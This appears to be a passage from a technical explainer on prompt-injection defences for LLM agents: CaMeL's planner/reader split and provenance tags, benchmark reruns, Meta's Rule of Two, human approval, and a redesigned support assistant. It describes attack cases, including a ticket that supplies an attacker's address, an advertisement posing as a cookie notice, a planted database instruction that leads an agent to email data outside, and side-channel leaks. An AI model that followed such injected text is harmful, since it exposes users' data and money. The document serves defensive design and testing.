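In these designs, the model that reads the ticket also chooses the actions. In 2023, Willison proposed splitting these jobs between two models, a planner and a reader. The planner receives the user's request and can call tools, but outside text goes only to the reader, which has no tools. The planner can refer to the reader's output by a name, such as "summary 1", without reading it.

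This design has a flaw, because the reader's output still ends up in tool calls. If Dana asks the assistant to email a return label to the address in a ticket, a malicious ticket can't add a new action, but it can supply the attacker's address. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, addresses this by tracking where each piece of data came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the method, which would handle Dana's request like this:

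1. The planner receives Dana's request and the tool descriptions. It writes a short program that fetches the ticket, extracts an address and emails the label there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs the program, fetches the ticket and tags its text as coming from a customer.
3. The reader extracts the address. The interpreter tags the result as derived from the ticket.
4. Before sending the email, the interpreter applies the company's policy. If the address isn't registered to the customer, it refuses or asks Dana.

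The tags record both a value's sources and who may read it, according to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension of CaMeL. When a program combines values v₁ to vₙ into a new value v, a cautious rule is:

sources(v) = sources(v₁) ∪ … ∪ sources(vₙ)

readers(v) = readers(v₁) ∩ … ∩ readers(vₙ)

Suppose a draft reply uses customer A's record, which A and the support staff may read, and a finance memo, which only finance staff may read. Nobody may read both, so the interpreter won't send the draft to A, even if the model has paraphrased the memo.

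*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines CaMeL's guarantee in two parts. The first is control-flow integrity: the agent's tool calls stay within a plan determined by the user's request and other trusted information. Outside text can influence which branch of the plan runs, but it can't add a branch. The second is that the company's policy applies to every tool call. An attacker who completely fools the model that reads outside text therefore still can't add a tool call. But that model can return a false summary, and CaMeL doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

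### How much usefulness CaMeL costs

CaMeL's designers wrote that it "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark". *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it as performing tasks about as well as an undefended agent. Tallam and Miller put its completion rate at 67%, but they cite a different paper for this figure.

Later reruns confirmed that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks but found a much higher cost. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) also reran it, using AgentDojo's banking tasks.

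| Rerun | Successful attacks | Clean tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, Qwen3-max | 21.2% undefended, 0% with CaMeL | 66.3% undefended, 43.1% with CaMeL |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues, several cooperating agents, no data policies | 12.9% undefended, 0.2% with CaMeL | 21.6 percentage points lower with CaMeL, on a separate benchmark |
| Garby and colleagues, banking tasks | None with data policies on | About half as many with the policies on as with them off |

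The rows suggest that a company using CaMeL should expect to lose a noticeable share of tasks, but they don't show which team ran it best, because the models and set-ups differ. CaMeL was also slow in Li and colleagues' timing test, with an overhead of 12.95 times, compared with 1.63 for ToolFence.

Much of the loss comes from having to write the whole plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that opens a ticket and finds two orders can look up both, but CaMeL's planner must have planned for that possibility. Peters-Gill and colleagues also saw programs carry on with data for the wrong machine or dates because the planner couldn't check the result. *MetaPermit* (2026) examined runs with another model, MiniMax-M2.7, and found that it usually fetched the right information but stopped before finishing the user's task. Testers should therefore count both blocked attacks and completed tasks.

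The loss is smaller when the model plans better. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' test, the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, lost an average of 13.4 percentage points, compared with 21.6 across all five models.

### What CaMeL leaves uncovered

The data policies provide much of the protection in Garby and colleagues' rerun, but they also account for much of the cost. The rerun paired 16 banking tasks with nine attacks. In 97 of the 144 pairs, the attack needed an action that the user's task would never include, so separating the planner from the reader was generally enough to stop it. In the other 47, the attack needed only actions already in the plan, such as a payment. With the policies off, 138 of 141 of these attacks succeeded on one model, MiMo-v2.5.

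Peters-Gill and colleagues also left the policies off but saw almost no successful attacks. The two studies used different models and perhaps different attack texts. Garby and colleagues' result is the safer guide for a company that plans to run CaMeL without policies, because it shows what an attacker can do when the plan already includes the tool the attack needs.

Users sometimes deliberately ask an agent to follow instructions in outside text. If a user asks an agent to pay a bill as a file instructs, and an attacker has replaced the file, data tracking can't detect that the new payment details are false. Attacks succeeded this way in two of 1,296 attacked runs of Garby and colleagues' own system. In another case, a user asked CaMeL to follow a file's instructions precisely, and its planner wrote a program that could call whichever tool the file named. With the policies off, this removed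 the separation the design depends on.

The tracking can have gaps. For example, a program might change a variable only if a customer's balance is low. If the balance is high, CaMeL leaves the variable tagged as public, and anyone who sees that it is unchanged can infer the high balance. Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL's retry loop can reveal a secret one bit at a time, because whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on the secret. Tallam and Miller add that the number of requests a program makes, or the time it takes, can reveal data in the same way.

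#### Agents that use a screen

An agent that clicks through websites must handle far more possible situations than one that calls well-defined tools. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL for such agents. The adapted system's plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five and four on AgentDojo. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks.

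An attacker could still mislead the component that reads the screen. In one attack, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The plan allowed the agent to close cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's website. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering, because the attacker chooses among actions that the plan already permits. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) also concludes that a trusted plan alone can't prevent branch steering, and adds limits to each branch.

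#### Several agents

Giving every agent its own CaMeL doesn't necessarily protect a group of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinator asked a database agent for information about job applicants, then told a notification agent to send a colleague a summary on Slack. They planted an instruction in the database. The coordinator's planner never saw it, but the coordinator's program put the summary into its message to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole message as its user's request and also emailed the data to an outside address.

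To prevent this, Peters-Gill and colleagues gave the agents two separate channels, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The design lowered the average attack success rate from 0.2% to zero in their benchmark, which had 949 attacked tasks for each of five models. Performance on tasks without attacks, measured on the separate benchmark, fell by another 3.2 percentage points.

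A tester can check the separation by putting a canary in the database and searching everything each planner receives. If the canary appears in a planner's input, outside text has crossed the boundary, even if the model ignored it.

### Meta's Rule of Two

CaMeL requires a company to rebuild its agent. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler rule for reviewing a design. Within one session, an agent should be able to do at most two of three things: (A) process untrustworthy input, (B) access sensitive systems or private data, and (C) change something or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, such as human approval.

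The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta but covers more kinds of harm, because property C includes changing data as well as sending it out. For an email assistant, Meta suggests accepting mail only from trusted senders, removing access to private data, or restricting replies to trusted recipients and drafts that a person has checked. An agent can also change which properties it has during a session. It might, for example, search the web first, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens internal systems.

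One objection is that an agent with only two of the properties can still be dangerous. For example, an agent that reads strangers' text and posts publicly could spread a false claim without access to private data. The diagram in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a repost of Meta's article, nevertheless labels every combination of two as "Safe". Meta is more careful in the text, stating that the rule doesn't cover excessive privileges, mistakes or less serious results of prompt injection.

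The properties are also broad. Access to one customer's record and access to 200,000 records both count as B, although the second could lead to far more damage. The term "trusted recipient" is also hard to apply to the support assistant, because the customer who receives the reply may be the attacker who wrote the ticket. A data-flow rule handles this better because it lets each customer receive only their own data.

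Evoke Security (2025) objects that relying on human approval shifts the burden to the user. Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning blindly. The rule is still a quick way to find designs that need closer review, but passing it shouldn't replace that review.

### When human approval helps

Human approval works best for rare, irreversible actions that the approver can judge. Dana can tell whether a broken kettle justifies an £89 refund, but not whether an unfamiliar web address belongs to a courier or an attacker.

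She also needs to see the action itself, not the model's description of it. For a refund, ordinary software should show the exact amount, the card that will receive it, the order, and where each value came from. If the amount comes from the order record but the card number comes from the ticket, the screen should highlight the difference. The executor should then tie her approval to that exact request, as SecureClaw does.

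People discuss approval fatigue more confidently than the evidence supports. Li and colleagues cite earlier work for the claim that users accept the vast majority of permission prompts. A high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are legitimate. If one request in 1,000 is malicious, a perfect reviewer will accept 99.9% of requests. To test for approval fatigue, a study would need to measure the share of malicious requests that people approve, and whether it rises as they see more prompts in a day.

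With the employer's permission, testers can measure how often staff approve bad requests by mixing harmless imitations into the normal queue. Suppose an attack reaches the approval screen in 3% of attempts, and staff wrongly approve one in five. Approval then cuts each attempt's chance of success from 3% to 0.6%, but 100 independent attempts still have a 45% chance of at least one success.

Tallam and Miller recommend asking users for approval less often. In their scheme, reading non-sensitive data needs no approval, changes within the user's own environment need a light confirmation if any argument is untrusted, and irreversible or external actions need stronger approval. The Frontier Model Forum also recommends confirmation for high-stakes or irreversible actions. It warns that oversight may be illusory if people approve requests without checking them, and that reviewing every output becomes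 impractical when many agents work in parallel.

### The support assistant, redesigned

The appliance company can combine several of these designs. When Dana opens a ticket, the application issues a token limited to that ticket's customer. A reader model without tools turns the ticket into a form with the product, the fault, the order number and the remedy the customer wants. Software checks that the order belongs to the customer. The planner receives only Dana's request and the tool descriptions. It writes a plan with a branch for each possible remedy, and the remedy on the form determines which branch runs.

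Another model, which has no tools, drafts the reply from the ticket, the customer's record and documents that customers may read. The mail service sends the reply only to the customer's registered address. Dana approves every refund, and attachments open in a container without network access. The company also closes the other outbound routes, such as images in the assistant's answers.

| Attacker's goal | After the redesign | Useful task lost | How a tester confirms it |
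|---|---|---|---|
| Read customer B's record through A's ticket | Impossible | Cases that involve two customers, such as a gift | Request B's record directly with A's token; the database must refuse |
| Email a record to an outside address | Impossible | Replying to a new address, or copying in a repair firm | Propose another recipient, then change the recipient after approval; the mail stand-in must receive neither message |
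| Add an action that isn't in the plan | Impossible | Steps that turn out to be necessary only after reading the ticket | Put a canary in the ticket and search the planner's entire input for it |
| Get internal notes into a reply to A | Impossible if the notes have correct labels | Quoting a helpful internal note | Put canaries in the notes, request replies based on them, and check a sample of real labels |
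| Reach other systems through an attachment | Less likely, because the container could have a flaw | Opening files that need an online service | Try to reach a test server, credentials and other tickets' files from inside the container |
| Get a refund with a false claim | Less likely | Instant refunds | Submit false claims and count how many refunds staff approve |
| Mislead Dana with a false summary | Less likely | None, if she can still open the original ticket | Compare the summaries of clean and malicious tickets, and report the error rate |

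"Impossible" means the attack fails whatever the models do, as long as the token service, database, interpreter and mail service work correctly. A few direct tests can find an ordinary mistake in these components, though testers should repeat the tests after every change. Testing the defenses in the last two rows takes many attempts, because the results depend on how models and people behave.

The design also has to handle impersonation. Anyone can use the public ticket form, so an outsider might submit a ticket in customer B's name and get a token that covers B's record. The reply would still go to B's registered address, but this protects B only if a ticket can't change that address, so customers would have to log in to update their contact details.

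Dana can also no longer ask for the whole week's backlog in one request. The application could run each ticket as a separate task with its own token, but then the assistant couldn't notice that twenty customers have reported the same faulty thermostat. The company could give that job to a second agent that reads only the completed forms and can't send email.

### Strict separation or layered defences

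Supporters of strict separation argue that an attacker can keep trying until a probabilistic defence fails, which is why Willison distrusts detectors. A more persuasive ticket might get past a detector, but it doesn't weaken a rule that ties a token to one customer.

Supporters of layered defences can argue that a secure agent is useless if it can't finish its work. Employees may switch to a less secure tool if the official one fails half the time. Someone also has to write and maintain the policies, which Tallam and Miller expect to become inconsistent in companies with hundreds of tools. Some models already resist ordinary attacks well. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, so adding CaMeL could only reduce its usefulness there.

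That result is weaker than it looks because the benchmark used a fixed set of attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues themselves warn that it doesn't show immunity to attackers who adapt. In Anthropic's coding test, for example, a stronger version of the same automated attacker was far more successful.

ToolFence lets a separate model approve a step that the original permissions left out. On AgentDojo with Qwen3-max, it stopped every attack and completed 64.3% of tasks without attacks, only two percentage points less than the undefended agent. But the approving model can make mistakes, and 29.4% of attacks still succeeded on AgentLAB, a benchmark of attacks that unfold over many steps. On the same benchmark, 35.2% of attacks succeeded against CaMeL, which shows that a guarantee about the plan doesn't rule out every harmful result. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) avoids the split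 between planner and reader by using a programming language's type system to check what the agent's code may do with data. The resulting agent's usefulness was comparable to CaMeL's.

A Frontier Model Forum brief advises companies to limit tools and actions with fixed controls outside the model's reasoning, rather than relying on detection alone. Classifiers and model training can then reduce the number of attacks that reach those controls. The brief also recommends keeping directories of vetted tools and testing any other tool in a sandbox before giving it real data.

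The choice depends largely on whether the company can describe the necessary steps before the agent reads any outside text. That is realistic for most support tickets but not for open-ended research, where each page determines what to read next. The company could give a research agent no private data and no ability to change anything important, and rely on detectors for the remaining risk. For the support assistant, it could test the strict design on a month of old tickets and count how many the assistant completes. If it completes 80%, staff can answer the rest with help from an assistant that reads and summarises but has no tools.
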